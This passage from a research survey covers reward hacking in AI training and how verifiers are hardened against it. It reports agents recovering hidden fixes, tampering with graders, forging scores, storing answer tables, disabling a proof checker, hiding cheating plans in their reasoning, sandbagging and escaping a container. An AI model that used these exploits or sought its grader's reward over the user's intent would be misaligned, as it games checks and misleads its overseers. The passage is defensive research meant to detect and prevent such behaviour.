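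Training can also spread habits that earn no reward themselves. This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait becomes more common if it is correlated with success, even if it doesn't contribute to that success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated model. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but traits that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and those that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. Similarly, if an agent tends to think about the grading script before it takes a successful shortcut, training may make it think about grading scripts more often. Such an effect may also have contributed to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's much higher exploit rate than V3's in Thaman's experiment.

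### Shortcuts in Qwen's coding models

Alibaba's Qwen team saw new shortcuts appear while training the model Qwen3-Coder-Next to fix real bugs from public projects. Developers had already fixed these bugs, so the team removed the later fixes from each project's history. As the agent became more capable, it learned other ways to recover them. The team couldn't disconnect the agent from the internet because it needed to install other software. In another run, the team blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a download tool, and gave the agent a message explaining what was prohibited. When the team read the trajectories by hand, the shortcuts had effectively disappeared. The agent also learned to work for longer, increasing its average from 50 to 130 steps per task.

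The team's later report, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), gives figures for a different model, Qwen-Turbo. The team had again cleaned up the project histories, and most attempts to exploit the environment no longer helped. Agents that tampered with the grading software, for example, passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of those passed. Because retrieval succeeded more often than average, further training would probably make it more common.

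The team therefore added a monitor that checked the commands, network access and edits in each trajectory and lowered the reward when it found a known type of shortcut. During training, an AI reviewer periodically searched a sample of trajectories for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
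|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who chose between these models by their test results would have picked the one that cheated more. But the improvement in the first row may be overstated, because the team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the result. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor did not cover, solutions that used it would have counted as honest. A detector not used in training would give better evidence.

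### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* judges a reward by three qualities. *Scalability* means a company can produce it cheaply enough for a whole training run. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent it captures. *Robustness* means it stays accurate on unusual work and as the model gets better at exploiting it. The Qwen team argues that most rewards have only two of these. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are scalable and can cover more of it, but a model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

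The team tried four kinds of reward.

| What supplied the reward | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, with the monitor | Fixing bugs | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| An AI judge that operates the web page | Building websites | Score with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' reactions | Everyday programming | SWE-bench Verified score was 59.8%, against 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations |
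| An AI agent that inspects the whole project | Building programs from scratch | Score was 23.5, against 21.6 for training on a random sample of the same size |

These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the rewards. The team could not rely on the tests until an AI judge had removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests did not match the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks.

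The team first scored websites with judges that looked only at the code and screenshots. The model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The replacement plans a series of clicks and other actions, runs them in a real browser and scores what happens. With this change, extra code helped only if it changed how the page worked.

The user feedback came from 125,528 sessions in which the company's own engineers used a coding assistant. An AI model labelled each user message as approval, disapproval or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of messages showed disapproval and 3.5% showed approval, since people usually move on when the work is good. Dropping the rejected work from the training data lowered the average SWE-bench score from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because rejected work still contains a lot of useful code. The method that worked best kept the neutral work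 as ordinary examples and trained the model away from behaviour users had rejected.

The evidence for the whole-project evaluator is weaker. Early versions often approved code without running it, fixed the producer's bugs before scoring, or explained away failed tests. The final version chose better training examples than random selection did. But training on all 19,050 attempts, good and bad, gave a slightly higher score (24.8), although it took more computing.

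The report's main claim is that a verifier must keep improving along with the model it trains. At first, even a crude verifier can tell better work from worse. As the model gets stronger, it may find ways to exploit the verifier, or it may score so well on everything that the verifier no longer separates good work from excellent work. In the formula above, equal rewards make $r_s - r_h$ zero, so training produces no further change. Either way, further progress requires a better verifier, which will also eventually become inadequate as the model improves.

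The new shortcuts that Qwen3-Coder-Next found fit this account. But the experiment with Qwen-Turbo compared using a monitor with using none, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from updating the monitor. The Qwen team also goes too far in calling reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization" against an imperfect objective. It cites Skalse and colleagues, who proved that nearly all proxies can be hacked but cautioned that this does not mean a model will hack them.

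### From one shortcut to wider misbehaviour

A model can carry reward hacking over to tasks it did not train on. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several small models in an environment designed for studying reward hacking, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after training on example answers to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models used different exploits on HumanEval from those they had learned in training, so they had apparently learned something more general than a single exploit.

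Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also produce others that seem unrelated, which is called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. One interpretation is that the model learns to play a generally bad character, and that writing insecure code is just one sign of that character.

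Reward hacking seems able to have the same effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more on unfamiliar prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment clearly rose when a model began to reward hack, with no such rise in runs that never learned to do so. The runs may have differed in other ways, but the timing makes reward hacking the most likely cause.

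### Models that aim at the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that, regardless of what the user asked for. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*. It overlaps with reward hacking but is not the same, as two examples from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) show. A simple game-playing program that earns points by driving a boat in circles is reward hacking, but it cannot be reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that avoids hard-coding answers only because a grader would probably detect it is reward-seeking, even though its code is what the user wanted.

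That second model would pass any test that rewards good behaviour. To detect it, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used double quotation marks and the second used single ones, both were following the grader. The grader and users had to have opposite preferences because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

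Let $R_1$ be the rate of some behaviour when the grader prefers it and the other party does not, and $R_2$ the rate when their preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_1 - \operatorname{logit} R_2, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}.$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

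They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
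| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke its promise in close to 87% of runs before it saw any documents, so the notable result is the fall to 9% when it believed that the grader valued honesty. Later versions of o3 also sided more with the grader on programming style, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. Preferences between users, leadership and the law, which served as a control, changed comparatively little. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

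These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3 by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference.

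Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training, and suppressing it lowered the rewards the model earned. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which partly blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic has also begun research on reward-seeking to understand how such problems arise.

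More varied training could make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a company runs 10,000 training attempts. If it spreads them evenly over ten tasks, a trick that works on only one task can be practiced at most 1,000 times. If it spreads them over 1,000 tasks, that limit falls to ten. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task, so it can be practiced in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still become dominant if the training was varied enough.

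Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Reward-seeking and doing what the user wants are both such strategies, so variety alone does not determine which one training favours. Reward-seeking has the advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, which is a reason to fix faulty checks before training on them.

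### Permission to take the shortcut

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to keep the shortcuts a model sometimes takes in training from leading to wider misbehavior, not to prevent the shortcuts themselves. The developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, then leaves out that permission when people use the model. If emergent misalignment comes from learning to be the kind of assistant that cheats, permission should reduce it, because the model is no longer disobeying anyone when it takes the shortcut.

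In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that reward hacked with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used this technique in training its own models. The permission apparently has to be in the instructions. When the experiment used invented documents to teach a model that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, the model defended this belief even under hostile questioning, but this did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

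Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could still misbehave when the prompt resembled the instruction used in training. Some harmless instructions triggered the misbehavior, as did some that meant the opposite of the training instruction. The misbehavior decreased but did not disappear when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Both are common in reinforcement learning, so inoculation may work better there than in these small experiments, which trained models on fixed examples.

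Diluting the bad examples had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as code. Training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the problem either. A company that tested only with standard questions could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had fixed the model.

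### Penalties and the shortcuts they miss

Penalising shortcuts attacks the habit directly, and the formula for $\Delta p$ gives an idea of how good the detection must be. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a detector catches a share $d$ of shortcuts, and each one it catches loses its reward and costs a further penalty $c$. Shortcuts then do worse than honest work if

$$0.9(1-d) - cd < 0.3, \quad \text{or} \quad d > \frac{0.6}{0.9 + c}.$$

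With no extra penalty, the detector must catch more than 67% of shortcuts. With a penalty of 1, catching 32% is enough.

This assumes that every shortcut is equally easy to catch. If the detector always catches one of the agent's shortcuts and always misses another, training will eliminate the first and spread the second, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. The Qwen team regularly updated its monitor to find such shortcuts before they spread.

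Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, found that penalising a model when its written reasoning revealed plans to cheat could teach it to hide those plans while it continued to cheat.

Reasoning can become misleading even without such a penalty. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned to reward hack during training even when instructed not to, although the instruction delayed the behaviour and made it less common. The models' reasoning often presented the exploits as precautions against reward hacking. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify the same techniques as reward hacks when asked. A monitor that read only the reasoning could therefore miss exploits that were obvious in the code.

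Companies can combine several remedies. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) turned cases of reward hacking from early experiments into training examples for a stage before reinforcement learning. It also prepared the environments to prevent leaks of existing solutions, screened them for exploits and audited the agents throughout training. Preparing the environment has an advantage over penalties because it can stop the agent from earning reward through shortcuts that nobody would have detected.

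## Keeping the agent away from the machinery that grades it

Technical separation applies the idea of technical independence to files, programs and user accounts. It is meant to put shortcuts out of the agent's reach, whereas penalties and warnings are meant to change what the agent does when a shortcut is available. Thaman's hardened environment used several forms of technical separation.

### From the agent's actions to its score

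*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation into six stages. Someone sets up the environment, the agent works, some of its files pass to the grader, the grader computes a result, another program collects the score, and logs or feedback go back out. At each stage, the agent may be able to influence the score without doing the task. Five points need particular protection.

| Point on the path | What can go wrong | Main defence |
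|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Leftover files or running processes affect the tests | Grade in a fresh environment |
| Files handed over | They include more than the requested work | Transfer only listed files |
| Grading code | The agent changes the tests or the tools they use | Keep the verifier's own copies out of reach |
| Hidden answers | The agent copies them | Store them elsewhere and use new test inputs |
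| Score record | The agent's code writes its own score | Take the score from the grader directly |

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested locking the grading code to prevent tampering and restricting access to the test data to prevent its misuse. In tests with scripted attacks, each defence blocked only the attack it targeted. Using both blocked both attacks and added only about 2% to the running time.

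Many existing tasks lack such protection. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three models to pass 1,860 tasks without solving them, and hid the grading code from them. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Answers can also leak through feedback. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found that 60 of their training environments gave the model some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback or error messages.

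### The defences in Multi-step SWE

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps. In one task, the agent writes a program that runs Lua code, then upgrades it for each of four later versions of Lua. Each step starts from the agent's earlier code. The verifier has to run this code to test it, so the benchmark treats the code as potentially hostile.

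**A separate sandbox.** When the agent finishes a step or runs out of time, the system copies its workspace into a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The copy excludes any processes the agent left running and any changes it made to tools outside the workspace. Companies can use the same arrangement in training. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes applying an agent's code changes to a new sandbox before grading them.

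Copying the whole workspace would also copy anything else the agent had put there. Multi-step SWE can leave out compiled programs, as it does in the Lua task. A stricter system uses a transfer list, which names the only files or folders that may be copied. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SplitBench. In a task about extending a small scripting language, SplitBench copies the agent's source code changes but not its test changes. A transfer list may still admit files that alter the grading, or leave out something an honest solution needs.

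The verifier recompiles the program from the agent's source code, so the agent cannot submit harmless source code with a compiled program that does something else. It also searches the workspace for programs the agent did not write. Zarov and colleagues check whether a program is the agent's own work before running it. They point out that isolation limits what a program can do while it runs but does not prevent it from containing somebody else's software or a table of answers.

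The agent's code runs without privileges, under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score. The verifier stops the agent's processes before calculating the reward. *sudo L7* (2026) lists similar protections. In its setup, the grade comes from the grader's own output, so a forged score file has no effect.

An agent could still try to stop the tests from running. In Multi-step SWE, a step scores zero if the program does not compile, if fewer tests run than the verifier expects, or if grading takes too long. SplitBench fails an attempt if the environment running the agent's code crashes and marks it invalid if the evaluator's own infrastructure fails, so neither can count as a pass.

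In tasks about speeding up a program, the verifier generates new inputs during grading, one set to check correctness and another to check speed, so a program can't save its answers from the first check and return them in the second. Some other tasks rely on public test suites whose answers an agent might know, so the verifier changes details of those tests so that the answers change.

These changes have to be substantial. Zarov and colleagues tried to stop agents from using stored answers by renaming parts of the test programs and altering their spacing. One agent's table of answers still matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, compared with 289 for the best honest solution. The researchers consider newly generated programs the only complete fix.

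Grading each step separately also shows that an agent's own report is weak evidence that it completed the step correctly. In Multi-step SWE, the verifier failed 57% of the steps that agents called complete without mentioning any shortcomings, compared with 65% of all steps.

### Keeping the answers out of the test environment

Even in a separate container, the agent's code runs alongside the tests and often the expected answers, and only file permissions keep it away from them. SplitBench therefore moves the answers and the final decision out of that container.

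Suppose the agent has to add a feature that takes every other letter of a word, so that "abcdef" becomes "ace". A small program in the test environment runs the agent's code on "abcdef" and returns the output. A grading program outside the environment holds the answer, "ace", and compares the output with it. If the agent's code takes over the test environment and reports that every test passed, the report has no effect because the grading program accepts only values it can compare with the answer.

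AI agents converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to SplitBench, at a median cost of about \$10 each. SplitBench agreed with the original graders in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, and none of the 18 disagreements came from an error in SplitBench or in a conversion. However, the separation is incomplete in 87 converted tasks, where SplitBench still accepts the test program's own report on whether old features work. An agent could forge that report, but it would also have to pass the tests of the new feature.

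### Using a weaker model to harden a verifier

Securing thousands of verifiers by hand would take a long time. Zeng and colleagues automated the work with GPT-5.6-Luna, then tested the results against stronger models.

The system first runs a known solution in a disposable environment and records which files it changes. It uses this record to list the files to transfer to a separate sandbox for grading, and the list is deliberately broad at first. A model acting as the attacker then reads the grading code and tries to get full marks without doing the task. If another model confirms that the attacker cheated, a fixer changes the grading code, the environment or the transfer list. The attacker then tries to beat the repaired version, and the process repeats for up to 15 rounds.

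A repaired verifier must still accept legitimate solutions, because one that rejected everything would be impossible to cheat but useless. A reviewing model first checks that the repair has not changed what counts as completing the task. The system then runs every stored legitimate solution against the repaired verifier. Finally, a fresh agent that has seen neither the grading code nor a reference solution must complete the task.

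The last check caught a mistake that testing with the stored solutions had missed. In a task about building an image classifier, one repair shortened the transfer list. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but the fresh agent's program failed because it depended on a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer restored the file and kept its new protections.

The main experiment covered 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of attempts.

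| Condition | Original verifier | After separation | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded with no extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the grading code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone blocked most of the known exploits but barely affected an attacker that could read the grading code. The repair loop helped against both, mostly in its early rounds. When the attacker could read the code, its success rate fell to 76.8% after two rounds and by only another 13.7 points over the remaining 13.

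The remaining weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks. If a 12.1% chance of success applied equally to every attempt, an attacker with three attempts would succeed on

$$1 - (1 - 0.121)^3 \approx 32\%$$

of tasks. Opus 5 succeeded at least once on only 17.6%. A developer could therefore reasonably withdraw the tasks that still fail after hardening and keep the rest.

The gap between 12.1% and 63.1% suggests that much of the protection depends on keeping the grading code secret. Secrecy is hard to guarantee for a public benchmark because agents may have read its published code, as some had in the Hugging Face incident.

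Other versions of the experiment support the main design choices. With the code visible, Opus 5's attacks succeeded 86.6% of the time when the fixer could not change the transfer list, compared with 63.1% when it could. Removing the checks on legitimate solutions lowered attack success slightly, to 57.5%, but it also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 91.2% to 71.2%. Even with those checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5% on SETA, another set of tasks.

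The hardening cost about \$1.45 per Terminal Bench task, which is cheap enough for wide use. But Luna could both solve and hack all the tasks, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common such weaknesses are. The loop can also stop because Luna fails to find a remaining hack that a stronger attacker would find.

### Full marks from an isolated verifier

Zheng and colleagues describe two runs that received full marks even though each verifier was isolated from the agent.

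In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent submitted its source files, as the rules allowed, and the verifier rebuilt the project from scratch, which is good practice. But the files contained a setting that turned off part of the proof checker, so the verifier accepted an invalid proof.

In the second, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found a published copy of the hidden answers online and converted them into the required format. The resulting file passed all ten tests. Its contents were correct, so comparing them with the right answers could not have revealed how the agent obtained them. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same score.

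BenchShield, the system that Zheng and colleagues built to detect such failures, is based on a formal model of the six stages. The model has six conditions that a computer can check:

- The agent cannot see protected information.
- The agent cannot control the grading code or its tools.
- Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader.
- The score comes from the trusted grader.
- Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests do not count as passes.
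- Feedback and leftover files do not reveal protected information or affect later runs.

A seventh condition is that passing the check means what the evaluator intended it to mean. In the model, this is a question for review, because no rule about files and permissions can settle it.

A program called a model checker explores every state that the formal model can reach. It confirms that a safe configuration never breaks the six conditions, that at least one honest route to a pass remains, and that unsafe configurations produce examples of what can go wrong. This shows that the rules work together as intended, but not that a real container enforces them. BenchShield tries to check enforcement by recording what happens during each run.

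BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. Agents cheated in 60 of the runs. BenchShield identified 50 of these, gave no verdict on eight and found no evidence of cheating in two, but it certified none as clean. It wrongly flagged three of the 84 honest runs as cheating. A model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time on a separate sample. The GPT-5 judge that Gabor and colleagues tested did much better, but on short contest programs.

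Zheng and colleagues also checked which of 419 documented exploits in 178 tasks isolation would have prevented. For each of the first four conditions, a separate verifier environment would have closed the exploit routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. Running the agent without privileges would have closed roughly half of the routes for the first two conditions, and blocking internet access would have closed only 2%. None of the six isolation methods helped with how failed tests are handled or what a pass means.

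These figures probably overstate the reduction in cheating, because an agent that finds one route closed may try another. Zarov and colleagues saw this happen after they removed known fixes from the project histories in one environment. In a later audit, the agent downloaded the project or its fix from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others. Blocking the internet may therefore matter much more once the easier routes are closed.

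### What a protected score establishes

If all these defences hold, a score shows whether the submitted files produced results that pass the verifier's tests. It doesn't show how the agent made the files. It also doesn't show that the tests cover what the user wanted, since isolation cannot fix a poor specification or gaps in the tests.

Attacks on SplitBench give an idea of how often agents can still cheat despite this. Houlamy and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them, sometimes with access to the grading code but never to the hidden answers. It completed 307 attempts and succeeded in 64. Of those successes, 47 exploited weak tests already present in the original tasks, and none came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. In one task, the agent had to count the units of text in a dataset, and the test checked whether the right number appeared anywhere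 in the answer file. The agent passed by listing every number below ten million.

That experiment assumed that the containers were secure. The attacker was told not to try to escape, and the model's safeguards stopped another 53 attempts. Houlamy and colleagues note that agents in the Hugging Face incident did escape a container through a known operating system flaw. An evaluator therefore has to keep the isolation software up to date as well as configure it properly.

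A poor scoring rule can also reward useless work. One of the environments in *Avalon-M1* asked agents to write graphics software, and 93% of the visible tests of one feature expected the software to reject its input. The three highest-scoring programs rejected everything in those tests and scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest program scored 0.37. Isolation would not have changed these scores. For tests that ask a program to tell valid inputs from invalid ones, Zarov and colleagues now use a score that corrects for this:

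$$J = \text{share of valid inputs accepted} + \text{share of invalid inputs rejected} - 1.$$

A program that rejects everything gets $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, however many of the inputs are invalid.

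## How well independent AI verifiers work

A protected score is only as good as its tests, and someone has to write those tests or read the agent's trajectory. AI models now do much of both. Some experiments measure how many planted faults a model's tests catch. Others measure how well a model identifies cheating in trajectories that people have already labelled.

### Forty-six planted faults

Sion and April used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. Each had a specification with ten requirements, a correct reference program and a set of planted faults (46 across the three services). Each fault was one small edit to the reference program that made it fail the held-out tests but still pass the visible ones. Sion and April wrote the documents service themselves and had Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus write the other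 two, in case their own choice of faults favoured their argument. Before running the study, they pre-registered their main hypotheses and how they would test them.

The producer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and tests for each service. Another copy of Sonnet, in a fresh conversation, then wrote its own tests in two stages. In the first, it had the specification but not the program. In the second, it could read the program and received up to six slightly altered versions that had passed its tests, so it could add tests to catch them. Other runs used only one stage, or had GPT-5.5 do both. Sion and April ran everything five times per service. The table shows the share of planted faults each set of tests caught.

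| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh Sonnet, with the program from the start | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh Sonnet, both stages | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

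Compared fault by fault, the two-stage Sonnet verifier caught 11 of the 46 more often than the producer's tests did, and the producer's tests caught one more often. The other 34 were ties. If neither were better, each of the 12 untied faults would be equally likely to favour either side, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would be

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 12}{2^{12}} \approx 0.006.$$

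The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on a small number of faults. On the two services that other models wrote, the split was 7 to 0, and all seven faults were in room booking. In equipment loans, the producer and the fresh Sonnet verifier caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. The verifier was also unreliable on the subtle faults that the producer's tests missed. Two faults in the documents service tied a payment label or a place in a list of results to the login session instead of the user. Over five runs, the verifier caught them in six of ten chances, and the producer's tests never caught them.

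Most detections came from the first stage. In the two-stage runs, tests from both stages caught the fault in 186 cases, only the first-stage tests did in 27, and only the second-stage tests did in 7. Working from the specification alone also led the verifier to notice gaps in it. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, such as whether an empty payment label is valid. The two-stage Sonnet verifier raised that question in all five runs, while the producer never raised it.

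### False oracles and a faulty harness

A *false oracle* is a test that rejects correct work because it is based on a misreading of the requirement. Sion and April found false oracles by running every test on the reference program. The false-oracle rate was 0.7% for the two-stage Sonnet verifier, 2.3% for GPT-5.5 and 0.6% for the producer. Most of these tests required behavior that the specification didn't settle, such as accepting passwords made of characters that a computer cannot encode.

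A rate below 1% can still cause trouble when one failed test is enough to block a release. If a verifier writes 100 tests and each has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.993^{100} \approx 50\%.$$

The measured rate was much higher at first, because 7% to 11% of the verifiers' tests failed on the reference program. Most of those tests were sound, but Sion and April's test software could not handle a common way of writing one test for many inputs, so it recorded them as failures. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. They had already excluded invalid tests from the detection figures, so the defect made the verifiers look slightly worse than they were. When they ran these tests properly, the two-stage Sonnet verifier caught 221 of 230 cases (46 faults in five runs each), compared with 196 for the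 producer and 200 for GPT-5.5.

### No faulty programs, and so no reward hacking

Every program the producer finished in the main experiment passed the visible and held-out tests. The producer did not tailor its code to the visible tests, and its code and tests did not share a misreading of the task. The study therefore found no reward hacking and cannot show that an independent verifier catches it. It does show that a fresh copy of the producer's model writes more complete tests for a program that already works. These tests mainly protect against later edits that break the program.

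Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than the faults agents make themselves. All 46 were small edits to good code. An agent that has built its program around the visible tests may leave larger faults that are easier to find. But a fault that comes from a misreading the verifier shares will be harder to find than any of the 46. Sion and April acknowledge that measuring either effect would require tasks on which the producer sometimes fails.

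### Whether a different model adds independence

GPT-5.5, the verifier from another company, caught no more faults than the producer's own tests. Compared with the two-stage Sonnet verifier, it did worse on 13 faults, better on none and equally well on 33. This is only weak evidence against using a different model as the verifier, because the comparison involved one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may be worse than Sonnet at writing this kind of test, or it may have done less work, since it used about 70,000 tokens per program to Sonnet's 126,000. Swapping the roles, so that GPT-5.5 wrote the programs, would help to separate the explanations. Skill would be the more likely cause if Claude also did better than GPT-5.5 at checking those programs, and independence would be more likely if each model did better on the other's programs.

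The design was also unlikely to show any advantage from using a different model, because Claude had not made any of the planted faults. A different model could do better only by testing what Claude forgot to test, not by catching Claude's own mistakes.

Other research gives reasons to expect a modest benefit at best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed 99.9% of the time, although they have no publicly stated direct relationship. A buyer therefore can't assume that models with different brand names will make different mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar errors, which makes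 it harder to find a verifier that is both strong and different from the model it checks.

The effect of such correlation is easy to calculate. If two verifiers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of faults, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If two verifiers each miss 20% of faults, 4% of faults get past both when their misses are uncorrelated, and 12% do when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the second verifier catches two-fifths of the faults the first one misses, instead of four-fifths.

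Voting also helps less when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting did reduce failures in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents, but the baseline was the average program, which is easier to beat than the best one.

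At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions. A majority vote discards a right answer if only a minority of models gave it. A model checking software can often do better, because it can support an objection with an input on which the program fails, and one such input outweighs any number of favourable opinions. A panel of models is therefore more useful for finding faults than for approving work.

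Evidence on whether judges favour similar models is thinner. Some self-preference survived in Pombal and colleagues' mixed panel, and the older models Żatuchin tested favoured other models' text, but neither study measured how often a judge misses faults in software written by a similar model. For now, the best way to choose a verifier is by its measured detection rate on the work in question. A weaker model from another company is a poor choice unless tests show that it catches something the stronger one misses.

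### AI auditors and agent logs

Tests don't show how an agent got its result. To check that, a verifier has to read the trajectory, and researchers need reliably labeled trajectories to measure how well it does so. METR (2025) released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 trajectories from 21 models, for this purpose. People had reviewed 2,690 of them. The dataset included only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, and METR wrote that it had found few despite substantial effort.

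METR asked several models to rate each trajectory from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. The best auditor caught 87% of the cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, which was about as many false alarms as METR's staff could handle during an evaluation. Hiding the agent's written reasoning made little difference to these results, because a cheat usually has to appear in the code. But hiding the reasoning made it harder to detect *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

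Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, the agent had tampered with the clock that timed its program, but OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and praised its legitimate optimisations. Using other methods, METR also found a few obvious cases that the auditors had not flagged.

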